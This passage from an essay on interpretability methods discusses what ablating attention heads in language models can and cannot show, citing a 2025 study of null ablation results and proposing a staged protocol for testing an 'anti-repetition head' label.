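None of this applies to attention heads. Researchers can remove a head, restore it and rerun the same prompt, and they can do this for every head in the model. The weights stay fixed, so any compensation must come from self-repair within a forward pass or from changes in the generated text. Researchers can also report the distribution of effects across all heads, so readers can see whether a striking pair comes from the tails.

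All this makes it much easier to establish that removing the head caused the failure, but it helps far less with deciding what the head does. Putting the missing part back into Gregory's radio would stop the howl, and doing so a hundred times would prove that removing the part causes howling, but the part's function still wouldn't be to suppress howls. Jonas and Kording could damage any transistor exactly in their simulation and start again, and their lesions were still misleading.

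They could recognise the mistake because they knew how the processor worked. Nobody understands a trained language model that well, so a wrong label for a head can go unnoticed for a long time unless someone tests its predictions. However, researchers can often see roughly what a head writes by measuring how its output changes the logits of particular words, which is information that a lesion alone doesn't provide about a brain region.

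### When removing the head changes nothing

It is also unsafe to conclude that a head plays no part in a behavior because ablating it caused no failure. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studied 79 small language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should write "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?"

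In all the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was also the one in the main clause, so a model could have learned to move either the first auxiliary or the main one. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Every model was perfect on the familiar kind of sentence, but the models differed on sentences like this one.

Li and colleagues looked for heads that, on familiar sentences, placed more than 0.2 of their attention on the main auxiliary just before the question began. They found such heads in 59 models and none in the other 20. The precision and recall they report imply that about 45 of the 59 mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20. The attention pattern was therefore a useful but far from perfect sign of how a model would behave.

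They then ablated the attention patterns in the 59 models. Replacing the patterns with average ones changed the probability of the main-clause answer by +0.002, and replacing them with uniform attention changed it by −0.007. Neither effect differed reliably from zero, and all the models stayed perfect on familiar sentences. From the ablation results alone, a researcher would probably have dismissed these heads and missed a sign of which rule the model had learned.

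The null result has several possible explanations. The pattern may be a by-product of learning the main-clause rule and play no part in applying it. Other kinds of heads may supply the same information. The ablation also left the heads writing to the residual stream, so removing their outputs might have had a larger effect.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained 270 models of one to three layers to classify strings of brackets. The training data fitted both a simple rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a stricter one (correct nesting). Two types of head tracked whether brackets closed too early, and models with either type were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Making attention uniform made models with one type follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models with the other type follow it more, so the attention of those heads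 was partly suppressing the behaviour that their presence predicted.

The effect of an ablation also depended on the inputs. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often had large effects on strings where the two rules gave different answers. Across models, the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that a null result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the size of the gap may differ in large language models.

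### A protocol for a head whose removal causes loops

Suppose, as an invented example, that removing one head from a model raises the share of answers that end in a loop from 4% to 30%. The label "anti-repetition head" could be right, as it would be for the copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 small, but Gregory warned against inferring a function from this kind of failure alone.

The protocol proposed here tests the label in stages:

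1. **Fix the measurements.** Define a loop in advance, for example as ten tokens that repeat three times within 100. Choose the head on one half of the prompts and run everything else on the other half. Confirm that the hook removes only that head, and run the intact model twice to measure the noise.
2. **Compare it with other heads.** Remove every other head in the same layer and the two neighbouring layers, one at a time. With 32 heads per layer this gives 95 controls, so if none causes as many loops, $p = 1/96$, or about 0.01.
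3. **Change the replacement.** Repeat the ablation with the head's mean output on text that the intact model wrote, and with outputs from unrelated texts.
4. **Look for other damage.** Count gibberish, early stopping and wrong answers as well as loops. Include short questions and long tasks on which the intact model is neither perfect nor hopeless.
5. **Look at the moment before the loop.** Take a text that ends just before the first repetition, and feed it to both models. Measure how much the head directly adds to the logit of the word that would begin the repetition, and to the logit of the word that the intact model prefers.
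6. **Test the two main explanations.** A suppressing head should lower the logit of whichever word is about to repeat, so if the researchers change that word from "train" to "boat" throughout the text, its output should now lower "boat". A head that supplies content should do something else: if they give the model its output from a text on another subject, the next words should shift towards that subject. Restating the missing content just before the model continues should also prevent many of the loops, even with the head still off.

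Greedy decoding can turn a small change into a loop, so the researchers should also repeat the main comparison with random sampling. The possible results support very different claims:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| No increase in loops on the held-out prompts | The model doesn't need this head to avoid loops on these prompts; other heads may do the same job |
| Many control heads cause as many loops | Loops are a common result of damage to these layers |
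| Loops with zeros, but not with the other replacements | The model needs the head's usual constant output |
| Loops along with gibberish and failures on short questions | Removing the head causes general breakdown |
| More loops than all controls, with every replacement, and little other damage | Removing this head specifically causes loops on prompts like these |
| The same, and the head supports new content that the model can also take from a restatement | The head supplies content, and the model loops without it |
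| The same, and the head lowers the logit of whichever word is about to repeat | The head suppresses repetition |

Only the case in the last row justifies the name "anti-repetition head". The case in the row above would produce the same loops, but the name would be wrong, just as "howl suppressor" is the wrong name for the radio part.

The head may also pass both tests in step 6, because one head can suppress repeated words in some contexts and supply content in others. The researchers could then sort the prompts by which effect is larger at the start of the loop, and check whether restating the content helps mainly on prompts where the head was supplying it. If it does, the head has two functions, and the researchers should state which kind of prompt each claim applies to.
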